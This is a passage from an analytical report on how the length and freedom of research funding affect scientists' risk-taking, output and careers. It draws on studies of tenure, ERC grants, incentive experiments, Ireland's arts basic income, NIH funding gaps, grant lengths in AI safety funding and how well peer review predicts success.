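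In all 15 disciplines, a smaller share of papers ranked among the most influential 5% in their subfield after tenure, and the absolute number of such papers generally fell too. An earlier study by Jonathan Brogaard, Joseph Engelberg and Edward Van Wesep, *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (2018), found a similar pattern at leading economics and finance departments. Both the number of papers and the share that were very highly cited peaked around tenure and fell for a decade, while the number of poorly cited papers rose.

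At least some of this decline would occur even if tenure changed nobody's behaviour. Universities give tenure to people who have just done well, and some of them did well partly through luck. Suppose every young professor can expect one highly cited paper in five years, but chance decides who gets none, one or several. If the hits arrive independently, 37% of the professors will have none. A university that promotes only those with at least one will find that its new tenured professors averaged

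1 ÷ (1 − 0.37) ≈ 1.58 hits

before tenure. In the next five years their luck will be ordinary, and they will average 1. Their hit rate will fall by 37% although they are working exactly as before.

Real tenure committees look at much more than hits, so the true distortion is probably smaller. Tripodi and colleagues compared tenured professors with people from similar PhD programmes who had moved to Europe, joined government laboratories or not received tenure, and found no similar break in those people's publication rates. That makes age an unlikely explanation for the break. The comparison does not correct for luck, however, because nobody had selected those people in the same way at the same moment. Luck is less of a problem in Borjas and Doran's comparison, because their contenders had equally good runs before the medal and their luck was also likely to run out.

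Luck of this kind does not explain why professors' work became more unusual. Their papers cited more unusual combinations of journals after tenure, and about two thirds of the professors took up at least one new topic. Only about a third dropped an old topic, and nearly everyone kept at least one going, so this was much more cautious exploration than Smale's. Among the professors who took up a new topic, papers on it became hits more often than their post-tenure papers on old topics, but less often than their pre-tenure papers on those old topics.

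Novelty rose gradually, with no clear jump at tenure, unlike publication rates, which turned sharply. Job security might take time to affect novelty, since a new line of research takes years to produce papers. Professors might also become more adventurous as they gain experience, whatever their contract. Tripodi and colleagues report a correlation and do not claim that tenure caused the rise.

### The European Research Council

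The European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union set up in 2007, gives individual researchers large grants, usually for five years. Applicants choose their own subject but have to describe a project, so the grants are not fully unconstrained. The council says it wants high-risk research with high potential gain. Reinhilde Veugelers, Jian Wang and Paula Stephan tested whether it gets such research in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022).

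They measured risk by whether an applicant's papers cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together. This is the rival novelty score that Bornmann and colleagues found matched experts' judgements only some of the time. Applicants with a history of such papers were less likely to win, especially early in their careers, so the council appears to have selected against the risky research it exists to support. The difference held even among applicants who had already written a paper in the top 1% of their field, so the panels were not just rejecting unconventional researchers with no record of success.

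The grants did little to make up for this. Senior winners took no more risk afterwards than comparable applicants who lost. Early-career winners did take more risk than applicants who reached the second stage and failed, but partly because the losers became more cautious. Suppose 20% of the papers in both groups are novel before the competition. If winners stay at 20% and losers drop to 15%, the comparison shows a five-point effect of winning although the winners did not change. The grant still made a difference, because without it the winners might have dropped to 15% as well. But in that case the grant is preserving a willingness to take risks that young researchers already had, and the competition is making the losers more cautious.

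Evidence on whether ERC money produces more or better papers is also mixed. Comparisons of applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, such as *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (2023), have found no clear effect on output or citations.

Research without project grants is not always more novel, either. *Funding model and creativity in science* (2018), by Jian Wang, You-Na Lee and John Walsh, compared Japanese research paid for by competitive project grants with research paid for by the universities' own budgets. Grant-funded papers were more novel on average, but this advantage held only for senior researchers and men. For junior researchers and women, university-funded papers were at least as novel. High-status scientists may feel able to propose unusual ideas to a committee, while others may save theirs for funding that needs no committee's approval. If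 so, unconstrained funding would change the work of unknown researchers more than that of famous ones, yet most programmes that offer it choose people who are already successful.

### Why freedom raised impact in one case and not in others

HHMI investigators, Fields medallists and tenured professors all moved towards new subjects when they became more secure. This pattern is fairly persuasive because the groups are so different, even though each study has problems. The main exception is the ERC's senior grant winners, who had promised to carry out a project.

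The studies' findings differ more on the spread of results. Only the HHMI investigators had both more failures and more triumphs, which is what supporters of free funding often say it produces. Medallists had more years without a single cited paper, and tenured economists wrote more papers that few people cited, but in both groups the best papers also became rarer, at least by citations.

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found, across millions of papers and patents, that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. If freedom leads researchers to change subject, and changing subject lowers the typical paper's impact, then the record of the medallists and professors is to be expected, while HHMI's result is surprising.

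The difference has at least three possible explanations. HHMI may have picked scientists who were about to do their best work anyway. Its money may have let biologists who moved into a new subject hire people with the skills they lacked. Or the difference may come from what followed the award, since HHMI investigators had five years of security and then a review that could end their appointment, while nobody takes back a Fields Medal and universities rarely revoke tenure. In Manso's model, tolerance of early failure works only when combined with a large reward for later success, and of these three groups the HHMI investigators still had the most to gain or lose.

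The published comparisons don't show which of these explanations is right, and all three may be partly true. If selection explains the difference, copying HHMI's terms would achieve nothing without HHMI's skill at choosing people. If money explains it, a small fellowship with complete freedom would disappoint. If the later review matters, a funder should be wary of removing it, because medallists and tenured professors already have freedom without a review, and their most influential papers became rarer.

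## Experiments and surveys on longer and freer funding

Random assignment avoids the selection problem that makes the HHMI results hard to interpret. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, used it to test the kind of contract that Manso's model recommends for exploration. Participants at Harvard Business School ran a computerised lemonade stand for about an hour under randomly assigned pay schemes.

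### The lemonade stand

Each participant ran the stand for 20 rounds, choosing a location, a colour, a price, and the amounts of lemon and sugar. There were about 6.2 million possible combinations. After each round, the computer showed the profit and one piece of customer feedback, such as a complaint that the lemonade was too sweet. In a letter, the previous manager recommended selling sour, expensive green lemonade in the business district, but admitted to never having tried anywhere else. This strategy earned decent profits, but selling sweet, cheap pink lemonade near a school earned the most. Moving to the school without also changing the recipe or price lowered profits, which made the school look like a bad location.

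The experiment used a currency of francs, worth one cent each. The table shows the three main groups.

| Pay | People | Early choices outside the business district | Ended at the school | Profit in last round | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 francs a round | 51 | 60% | 60% | 120 | 102 |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% | 111 | 96 |
| Half of profits from rounds 11–20 | 47 | 82% | 80% | 140 | 111 |

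People in the third group lost no pay by failing in the first ten rounds, and had a strong reason to find a good strategy before the eleventh. Their profit in the last round was 26% higher than that of people who shared in all profits. Their average profit over all 20 rounds was also the highest, so the gains from their early experiments outweighed the losses.

The fixed wage is the closest of the three to a no-strings stipend, and it came second. Its lead over ordinary profit-sharing in the last round was small enough to be chance. People on the fixed wage explored a fair amount, but less carefully than the third group. They spent 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 31, and only 55% kept careful records, compared with 82%. Most recorded either everything or nothing. The more diligent ones achieved significantly higher peak profits, which fits Adam Smith's view that money without duties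 works for people who have their own reasons to try.

Ederer and Manso also tested the threat of losing funding. They gave 71 people the third group's contract but said the game would stop after ten rounds if profits were below 800 francs, a target that people could reach without exploring. The share of early choices outside the business district fell from 82% to 47%, slightly below the level under ordinary profit-sharing. Of those who got past the tenth round, only 45% ended at the school. Another 78 people faced the same threat but would receive 250 francs if the game stopped early, a payment that resembles HHMI's two years of support after a termination. Of those who got past the tenth round in this group, 65% ended at the school. The difference between the two groups is no longer statistically significant when people whose game stopped early are included, which weakens the evidence that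 the payment helped people find the school.

The contract might have worked as a hint, since an offer to ignore early losses suggests that exploring is wise. To rule this out, Ederer and Manso showed 70 more people both profit-sharing contracts and had each person roll a die to decide which one they got. Of those who got the contract that ignored early losses, 69% ended at the school, compared with 39% of the others.

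The fixed wage did far worse in a second game, in which 30 people prospected for gold over two rounds. One mountain yielded gold half the time. A second had a 35% chance of always yielding gold and otherwise never did. People paid a small fee to prospect but could stay at home for free. In the first round, 24 people tried the uncertain mountain when Ederer and Manso paid only for gold found in the second round, and 9 did when they paid for gold found in both rounds. On a fixed wage, 3 tried it and 25 stayed at home. People may find running a lemonade stand interesting enough to do for its own sake, but they probably don't feel that way about paying a fee to click on a mountain. Scientists usually enjoy their work, so the lemonade game is the better guide, but the gold game shows how much an unconditional stipend relies on that enjoyment.

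The tolerant contract also reduced the employer's expected profit when the new approach was unlikely to succeed. With only a 5% chance that the second mountain was rich, expected profit was about 59 nuggets under the tolerant contract, compared with 76 under ordinary profit-sharing, mainly because many people did nothing in the first round.

These games measure success quickly and exactly, which no research funder can do. They also gave people on the fixed wage nothing more to gain, whereas a scientist on a stipend can still hope for a better job or a famous result. A fellowship without conditions may work more like the third group's contract, provided the fellow cares about what comes afterwards. *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* (Huang, 2025) is a registered repeat of the lemonade experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States.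 The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

### Ireland's basic income for artists

Ireland tested unconditional money on a much larger scale and in people's actual careers. From August 2022 to February 2026, the government paid 2,000 arts and culture workers €325 a week. *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* (Baker, 2026) reports that the government chose them at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants and gave about 1,000 other people a small payment to take part as a control group. The income was taxable but did not depend on what the artists produced. *Ireland is paying artists a basic income in a pioneering scheme* (Ronald, 2026) explains that the scheme that replaced this pilot is open to a broad range of artists, including writers, actors, musicians, directors and make-up designers.

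Novara Media's *Ireland's Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success* (2025) reports that after two years, recipients spent 11 more hours a week on their creative work than the control group and 3.5 fewer hours on work outside the arts. The other 7.5 hours must have come from elsewhere in their lives, such as leisure or looking for work. Recipients had also made 3.9 more pieces of work than the control group in the previous six months.

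Recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7 out of 10, compared with 6 in the control group, according to RTÉ's *Minister publishes latest report on Basic Income for the Arts*. They were also less likely to go without necessities and less anxious or depressed. RTÉ also reports that they spent €333 a month more on their art, nearly a quarter of the pre-tax payment. In New York, a study by the Indiana University Center for Cultural Affairs and other institutions found that artists with a guaranteed income spent 19% more hours on arts work.

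The Irish government announced in October 2025 that it would make the scheme permanent, but the people in the pilot received their last payments in February 2026. An alliance of 65 recipients said many of them were "being thrown back into precarity", as The Irish Times reported in *'Enormous distress' among current arts income recipients after new scheme announcement* (2026). The new scheme again pays 2,000 randomly chosen artists €325 a week for three years. The payments then taper off over three months, and recipients must skip the next three-year round before applying again.

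More than 10,000 people applied for the new scheme. By early December 2026 the government had selected 1,247 of them and was holding the remaining places until it finished hearing appeals from applicants it had ruled ineligible. Baker points out that although the state has made the scheme permanent, each artist's place is as temporary as it was in the pilot and involves more bureaucracy. The government had still not published its final evaluation of the pilot.

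The trial is good evidence that unconditional pay doesn't make people stop working. It is much weaker evidence about breakthroughs, because neither hours worked nor the number of finished works measures how good the work is. The artists also reported their own hours, and they knew that good results might help to keep the scheme going.

Even with a better measure, it would be hard to detect a change in the rate of rare successes. Suppose one artist in 1,000 makes a masterpiece in any three-year period, and the payment doubles that rate. The 2,000 recipients would then make four on average instead of two. But a group that expects two will make four or more about 14% of the time by luck, so the trial could easily miss a doubling or mistake luck for an effect of the payment.

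Creatives Unite's *The Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland enables artists* reports, based on interviews with 52 recipients, that the steady income gave them time for research and experimentation. This may be the most relevant finding for research, but such interviews cannot show how much the control group experimented, or whether the experiments produced anything useful.

The official cost-benefit analysis also gives little reason to expect a large public return from the art itself. The pilot's net cost was just under €72 million. Better wellbeing accounted for almost €80 million of the benefits, according to the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* (2025), while audiences' engagement with the arts was worth an estimated €16.9 million. Improving artists' lives is a good reason to pay them, but a funder who wants discoveries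 would need most of the benefit to reach people other than the recipients.

Scientists may also respond differently because most already have a salary for doing research. An unconditional payment lets an artist spend less time on a second job, but it would free a tenured professor from little except grant applications. The Irish results apply better to independent researchers, who may have to take other jobs when their funding ends.

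### What professors would do with a longer grant

Myers and Tham asked American professors how they would use different grants. They emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 of the largest research universities and analysed replies from 4,175 who did research, in fields ranging from medicine to history. Only 3.3% of those they contacted finished the survey, but the respondents closely resembled those who didn't respond in grant funding and publications. A statistical correction that used randomly assigned reminders and rewards also made little difference to the estimates of how professors valued money and time.

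Each professor imagined receiving a grant for any research they liked. The grant's value varied at random from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length from two to ten years. The professors picked from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would let them make. Overall, 61% chose to expand ongoing projects, 53% to pursue riskier projects, 36% to work faster, 33% to pursue work less related to their current research, and 17% to make their work more accurate or reliable.

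On average, longer grants had no clear effect on risk-taking. They increased it among tenured professors but not untenured ones. Myers, quoted in Nature (2024), explains that someone who has to renew a contract every year or two cares more about performing in that time than about whether a grant lasts five years or ten. Long grants may therefore encourage risk mainly among people who already have secure jobs.

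Both groups put less weight on speed when the grant was longer. The size of this effect follows from a simple formula:

change in share choosing speed = −5.6 points × ln(new length ÷ old length)

For a grant 30% longer, the change is −5.6 × ln(1.3) ≈ −1.5 percentage points. Myers and Tham consider changes of 15–30% in a grant's length or value realistic, and these typically shifted the choice of strategy by only one or two percentage points.

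Larger changes would matter more. The effect of length on risk-taking was about 10 points greater for tenured professors than for untenured ones on the same logarithmic scale, so doubling a grant's length would widen the gap between the two groups by about 10 × ln(2) ≈ 7 points. The extra risk-taking would be worthwhile if the risks are good ones, but the change is modest.

Professors with larger hypothetical grants were more likely to expand their existing projects and somewhat less likely to take up new directions, though the second result is not statistically significant once Myers and Tham adjust for the number of effects they tested. This is some evidence against the idea that HHMI investigators changed subject simply because they had more money.

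The professors had to choose exactly two options, so the survey measures only their relative priorities and would not detect a grant that led someone to do more of everything. The biologist Carl Bergstrom told Nature that the small effects could also mean that changing a single grant does too little to alter scientists' overall incentives.

### The price of an extra year

In a second exercise, each professor imagined a donor offering a choice between a shorter grant of a stated value and a longer one, and said how much the longer grant would need to be worth to be equally attractive. On average, they would give up about $50,000 of a roughly $780,000 grant for another year to spend the rest.

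Myers and Tham fitted the answers to a formula in which a grant of value *A* and length *D* is worth

*A*^γ × *D*^(1 − γ)

to the researcher. They estimate γ at about 0.8, so a 1% increase in money is worth nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in length. For the median university grant, $300,000 over three years, a four-year grant would be equally attractive at

$300,000 × (3 ÷ 4)^(0.2 ÷ 0.8) ≈ $279,000

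so the researcher would give up about $21,000 for the fourth year.

This does not show that researchers are indifferent to stable funding. The extra year in the question came with no extra money, only permission to spend the same money more slowly, and most of the professors' salaries did not depend on grants. An independent researcher living on $300,000 would take a 25% pay cut if it had to last four years instead of three. The survey did not ask how much professors would value a promise of three more years at the same annual rate.

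Myers and Tham divided the professors into five groups by how strongly theory predicted they would prefer money to time. The group with the weakest predicted preference would give up about $71,000 for an extra year, and the group with the strongest about $44,000. Professors who valued money more tended to be older, do more expensive research, find fundraising easier and be more comfortable with risk. A funder that offers longer but smaller grants to encourage risk-taking could therefore attract unusually cautious applicants.

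Myers and Tham conclude that the terms of a grant matter more for who applies than for what the winners then do. The evidence about what winners do is fairly good, at least for realistic changes in length and value. The claim about who applies is more of an inference, because the survey measured preferences rather than actual applications. A professor who dislikes a grant's terms may still apply if the alternative is no grant.

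Responses to one real programme support their view that people would react differently. In 2015 part of the NIH began offering grants that lasted about 30% longer than standard ones but provided 10–20% less money in total. Some researchers welcomed the stability and flexibility, while others feared having to lay people off. Myers and Tham estimate that receiving one instead of a standard grant would change a researcher's strategy by only about one percentage point.

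### Why nobody has tested long grants properly

Researchers have had few chances to study the effects of long grants because hardly anyone gets one. Myers and Tham examined American university grants awarded between 2000 and 2012. Their data included grants of up to ten years, but terms longer than six years were extremely rare, partly because the NIH limits a single grant period to five years.

The professors who imagined a ten-year grant were therefore predicting their response to a kind of grant that almost none of them had ever held. People may be bad at such predictions, since someone used to renewing a grant every three years may not realise how much the deadlines shape their choice of problem.

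A trial with real money would be better, but detecting small effects requires very large samples. Detecting a change from 53% to 55% with 80% reliability would take roughly 9,800 researchers in each of two groups. At $300,000 each, the grants would cost nearly $6 billion. A large public agency could run a trial much more cheaply by randomly varying the length of grants it was going to make anyway. Nature reported that the US National Science Foundation announced in December 2023 that it would run experiments to improve its funding processes. A month earlier, the national funder UK Research and Innovation had launched a unit to find better ways of making funding decisions.

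### The Fast Grants survey

A survey that asked scientists about freedom gave a very different impression. Fast Grants began in April 2020 as an emergency fund for COVID-19 research, with a half-hour application and a decision within 48 hours. It raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants that year. Its founders then surveyed the recipients and published the results in a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021).

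In the survey, 78% of scientists said they would change their research program "a lot" if their "existing funding could be spent ..." Most (81%) said their research would become more ambitious, 62% said they would work outside their usual field, and 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that others considered unlikely.

The founders concluded that the grant system "clips the wings of the world's smartest researchers," but their evidence is weak. They did not say how many recipients replied, and the survey had no comparison group. The people asking the questions had recently given the respondents money and were known to dislike slow, cautious funders. Respondents who answered "a lot" could also have meant anything from a new experiment to a new field.

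In the same survey, 64% of recipients said that their COVID work would not have happened without a Fast Grant, but the founders thought that most might eventually have found the money elsewhere. It would be sensible to treat the 78% figure with similar caution.

Fast Grants recipients were also an unusual group. They ran their own laboratories or research programs, were already working on COVID-19, and often worked at top universities. Of those surveyed, 57% said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, while the professors in Myers and Tham's survey spent an average of 9% on fundraising. The two surveys may have counted this time differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that grants restrict Fast Grants recipients much more than they restrict the average professor.

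### How both surveys can be right

The surveys also asked about different changes. Myers and Tham's hypothetical grant could pay for any project, so every professor had the same freedom and only the length and value varied. Fast Grants recipients imagined losing the restrictions on all the money they already had. Suppose the share of scientists who would pursue risky projects were as follows:

| | Three-year funding | Six-year funding |
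|---|---|---|
| Tied to an approved plan | 30% | 31% |
| Free to spend on any research | 52% | 54% |

Myers and Tham would compare the two figures in the bottom row and find a difference of two points. Fast Grants recipients would be considering a move from the top row to the bottom row, a difference of more than 20 points. The numbers are invented, but they show that length can have a small effect even when freedom has a large one.

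Myers and Tham's results weakly suggest that freedom matters. In their survey, 53% of the professors chose riskier projects, compared with the 40% expected if they had picked two of the five options at random. But they might have answered the same way about a grant tied to a plan, which none of them was asked to imagine. Telling a random half of the professors that they had to stick to an approved plan would have tested this at almost no extra cost.

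Even if freedom greatly changes what scientists choose to study, their work may not get better. Most Fast Grants recipients wanted to work outside their usual field, and *The pivot penalty in research* found that papers tend to have less impact the further researchers move from their earlier work. Scientists know more than any funder about which ideas they have set aside, so their frustration deserves some weight. But they are also predicting the success of projects they haven't tried, which are easy to be enthusiastic about.

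## Short grants, funding gaps and the case for longer ones

The professors in Myers and Tham's survey would give up little money for an extra year of a grant, but most of them would keep their salaries if the grant ended. The people who work in their laboratories often would not, and some of the best evidence on unstable funding comes from tracking those people when grant money arrives late.

### Late renewals

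The NIH's main grant for individual laboratories, the R01, usually lasts four or five years, after which the scientist applies to renew it. A renewal can be late because Congress has not passed a budget, or because reviewers wanted a revised application. Among R01s that expired between 2005 and 2018 and that the NIH renewed, about 20% had a funding gap of more than 30 days. The median gap among that 20% was 88 days.

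*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) used payment records from 31 universities to compare laboratories with and without a funding gap. All of them eventually got their money, so the comparison measures the effect of waiting. Laboratories with a single R01 spent 52% less than uninterrupted ones over 16 months, and 96% less in the worst month. Laboratories with several R01s kept their spending steady. The estimates for publications were too imprecise to show whether output fell.

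Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, used tax records to follow about 4,200 people from 600 laboratories with a single R01. After a funding gap, they became 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of almost 40% that lasted at least five years. For graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD), the increase was 6.1 points. About half of the extra people without American jobs had apparently left the country, and most published less than before. Staff who stayed in American jobs earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued. Professors' employment did not change.

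Three points may sound small, but gaps are common. They affected about 20% of the staff, and 12.5% of all staff had no American job at the end of the period, so gaps account for about

(0.03 × 0.20) ÷ 0.125 ≈ 5%

of everyone who had dropped out of American employment.

The NIH does not delay grants at random, and it may hurry the renewals it likes best. But the interrupted single-grant laboratories do not look weaker, since they had published more than the others beforehand, about 12 papers a year compared with 9. Laboratories with several R01s provide stronger evidence. Tham and colleagues followed about 13,500 people in them and found that gaps had almost no effect on their jobs or pay. If gaps were only a sign of a struggling laboratory, these people should have suffered too.

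Funding gaps longer than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. Staff may leave because they don't know whether the money is coming, and a month of uncertainty could be enough to make them go. One scientist described a technician who had already started another job by the time the renewal came through.

### Sudden cuts

Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, studied what happens when a whole field loses funding. They found 61 narrow fields in which US federal funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered. They compared about 1,300 people who had relied on those fields for most of their funding with 16,700 who had relied on fields without such a fall.

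The cuts reduced researchers' publications by about 15%, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more cited. The chance of founding a high-tech company fell by about 80% of its average, while the chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled. Both chances started at only about 0.23% a year. Researchers replaced some of the federal money with company money, and these contracts often give the company the rights to the results, which probably explains the extra patents.

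These effects appeared only among researchers who had not won an award recently. Those with a new grant had time to wait for funding to recover. This is fairly direct evidence that a long grant protects researchers from a bad year, but it doesn't show that five years of funding produces better work than five one-year grants that all arrive on time.

According to *Retreating from Science*, US military funding of university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Young scientists who had military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry.

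### The grant terminations of 2025

In early 2025 the NIH unexpectedly terminated 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion. Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*, found that the terminations fell disproportionately on early-career researchers. R&D World's *Women early career scientists bore the brunt of 2025 NIH grant cuts* attributes this to their typical reliance on a single grant, which also made late renewals so harmful.

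There is less evidence about how the terminations affected research. In a Boston Globe survey of NIH grantees in Massachusetts, most of the 367 who replied had delayed hiring and a third had laid people off, according to Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia*. Scientists whose laboratories were in trouble may have been more likely to reply. In Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026), the Harvard biologist Sean Eddy, whose laboratory is now empty, estimates that the loss of funding set the work back by a decade and, at 60, does not expect to recover from it.

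*Science under Threat?* (2026) found no significant difference in output between American economists who relied more on federal money and those who relied less. This is only limited evidence that losing grants does not reduce output, because economists seldom need laboratory staff, the study had no data on which individuals had lost grants, and papers from 2025 and 2026 often report work that began years earlier.

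Fear of losing funding may also matter more than the funding lost so far. In *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain Survey Evidence from 2025-2026* (2026), 57% of young astrobiologists did not report that a delay in NASA's yearly call for proposals had affected their current careers, but 89% said delayed funding had affected their future careers.

### Time spent applying

Longer grants would also mean fewer applications. The best estimate of the time applications take still comes from *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2023), in which professors spent 9% of a 49-hour working week on fundraising and 37% on research, or about four hours of research for every hour of fundraising. In *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022), a sample of active scientists expected to spend about seven hours a week on fundraising,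 or 15% of their time.

People sometimes quote a much higher figure. Licitra, in *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research*, reports that American academics spend more than 40% of their federally funded research time on administration. That figure covers all administrative and regulatory work, much of which would remain even if grants were longer.

For a single application, *To Apply or Not to Apply* (2015) found that astronomers and psychologists spent an average of 116 hours as lead investigator and 55 as a co-investigator. At that rate, a lead investigator who applied once for five years instead of five times for one year would save

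4 × 116 = 464 hours

or more than nine working weeks. The saving may involve little loss of quality, since the hours spent on an application had no relationship to whether it succeeded. Some of the time is useful anyway, because writing a proposal can force people to plan.

AI may be making applications quicker to write. If so, longer grants would save applicants less time but reviewers more, because reviewers would have more applications to read. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 research funders in six countries rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025, and that AI probably played a significant part.

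### Carey's case for longer grants in AI safety

Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, has argued that funders in effective altruism, a charitable movement that supports a lot of AI safety research, should make grants of two to five years. Carey reports that individuals usually get about 12 months of funding, even when they are highly capable. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants in the field, asked applicants to apply as rarely as possible, but for established organisations this meant once a year. The largest organisations seemed to get money from Open Philanthropy every two to four years.

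Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered similar terms in its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical research. It expected a single project to last between six months and two years, with grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Two years is the shortest grant Carey wants. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, so they would save much less time than the nine weeks an astronomer might save.

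Carey says longer grants would save applicants and reviewers time and let researchers plan further ahead, but thinks career security matters most. People value it more as they get older, especially if they want children. Carey suspects grantmakers overlook this because most of them have more or less permanent jobs. Security may also be cheaper to provide than higher pay or a better office. Some researchers have applied every year without ever being refused, so committing to fund them for longer would cost their funders almost nothing. Carey expects these researchers would return any money they did not need.

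How cheap the promise is depends on the chance of renewal. A researcher on yearly grants with a 90% chance of each renewal has a

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

chance of surviving the four renewals needed for five years of work. That is a one-in-three chance of losing the job, for someone whom the funder likes nine times out of ten. (This treats each decision as independent. If the funder becomes more confident after the first renewal, the later ones are safer.)

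Suppose the researcher costs $100,000 a year. On yearly grants, the funder can expect to pay

$100,000 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) ≈ $410,000

over five years, compared with $500,000 for a five-year promise. The promise costs as much as a 22% pay rise on yearly grants.

| Chance of each renewal | Chance of five years' work | Expected cost of yearly grants | Pay rise that costs the same as a five-year promise |
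|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 92% | $480,000 | 4% |
| 90% | 66% | $410,000 | 22% |
| 70% | 24% | $277,000 | 80% |

Carey is clearly right about people in the top row, many of whom would probably take five years of security over a 4% rise. But the promise also changes least for them, because they were very likely to get the money anyway. It is still a bargain if they underestimate their chance of renewal, as someone who has to reapply every year may well do. A newcomer with a 70% chance of renewal might prefer an 80% rise.

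### Why funders keep terms short

A funder learns a lot from a researcher's first year. Suppose it backs ten newcomers, three of whom will be productive, and can tell which three after a year. Giving everyone five years costs 50 years of salary for 15 productive years. Giving everyone one year and then four more to the best three costs 22 years of salary for the same 15. If the funder wrongly drops one of the productive three, it pays for 18 years and gets 11 productive ones, which is still much better value per year of salary than funding everyone for five years.

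But a funder that gives short grants could drop someone like Max Perutz, who had little to show after ten years. The case for short grants is also much stronger for a first grant than for a series of them. By the third renewal, the funder has learned most of what a yearly review can show, but the researcher is still choosing work that will look good within a year.

Funders may also want to keep money for better opportunities. Tham notes that public agencies delay renewals when they expect stronger projects later in the year, and warns that the disruption can outweigh the improvement. In AI safety, a funder's view of what is useful can change within a single grant. Open Philanthropy ranked the topics in its 2025 call and predicted that the ranking would change. This is a good reason not to fund five years of work on a fixed topic, but a weaker reason not to fund a person for that long if they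 are free to change topics.

A funder's own income may be uncertain too. People were seriously discussing whether to close the Long-Term Future Fund in January 2022, and the FTX Future Fund collapsed later that year, leaving researchers without money they had expected. A careful funder would set aside the full amount of a long grant before promising it. With $1 million a year, it could then start two researchers each year on five-year grants, instead of funding ten on one-year grants. It would be supporting ten people by the fifth year, but fewer before then, which is a serious drawback in a field where the next few years may matter most.

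### Compromises

A funder can provide much of the security of a long grant for less money. With a rolling grant, the researcher starts with two years of funding, and each year the funder decides whether to add another year at the end. Anyone it turns down still has a year's pay left. A funder can also offer exit money, which starts when it declines to renew a grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave scientists two years of exit money. The payments can also taper. For example, three months at full pay followed by six at half pay would cost six months' salary.

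For the researcher with a 90% chance of each renewal, the expected costs over five years are:

| Arrangement | Pay left after a refusal | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly grants | None | $410,000 |
| Yearly grants with tapering exit money | Equal to six months' salary | $427,000 |
| Two-year rolling grant | One year | $444,000 |
| Five-year grant | No refusal possible | $500,000 |

Exit money costs less than a fifth as much as the full promise, because only about a third of such researchers would need it. It gives them time to find another job or funder, but not the confidence to start a four-year project. The rolling grant is somewhat better for starting long projects, though the yearly decision still rewards visible progress.

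Deciding on renewals early costs even less. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer expressions of interest within two weeks and to decide about two months after a full proposal, so a researcher on a yearly grant who applied in the seventh month could have an answer before the end of the tenth. An early warning that funding is uncertain, however, can do harm. One university's union contract required laboratories to tell staff six months ahead if their funding was not secure, and Tham and colleagues point out that people may then leave even if the renewal arrives on time.

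Researchers can also protect themselves with a second funder, as the laboratories with several R01s did. Suppose someone gets half their pay from each of two funders, and each has a 90% chance of renewing. In a given year, they have a 1% chance of losing all their pay and an 18% chance of losing half. They have to write twice as many applications, and the 1% holds only if the funders decide independently. Two funders that rely on the same donors or ask the same advisers could easily drop the same person in the same year.

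## Choosing people when there is no project to judge

A funder who lets recipients choose their own problems has only the person to judge, while a committee that awards project grants can read both the applicant's record and a plan. Most research on how well experts predict success is based on project grants, where the judges had more information than such a funder would.

### How well reviewers predict success

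The NIH gives each application a percentile score, with 0 as the best, and mostly funds applications in order until the money runs out. The largest study of these scores covered 137,215 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. A score about ten points worse went with about 20% fewer citations, or 15% fewer after adjusting for the applicant's publications, past grants and university. Reviewers had therefore noticed something that wasn't in the applicant's CV, probably in the proposal, and a funder who asks for no proposal loses that information.

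Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that range, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If one grant were picked at random from the more-cited half and another from the less-cited half, the more-cited one would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

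These findings are compatible. In the reanalysis, each extra point on the score (higher is worse) went with about 9.6 fewer citations, or about 96 fewer for ten points. But citations per grant varied much more than that, with a standard deviation of 574 in the full data. An agency that funds thousands of grants will benefit from a difference of 96, while a donor who picks three people will hardly notice it.

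Both analyses also found that scores are more informative at the very top. Fang and colleagues found that grants scoring 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest. In the original study, grants with scores near 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% by citations than grants with scores near 10, which is enough to double the average number. Reviewers can apparently recognise a few exceptional applications but can't rank the good ones below them. This is encouraging for a very selective funder such as the MacArthur Foundation, though 17% of the grants with a score of 0 received no citations.

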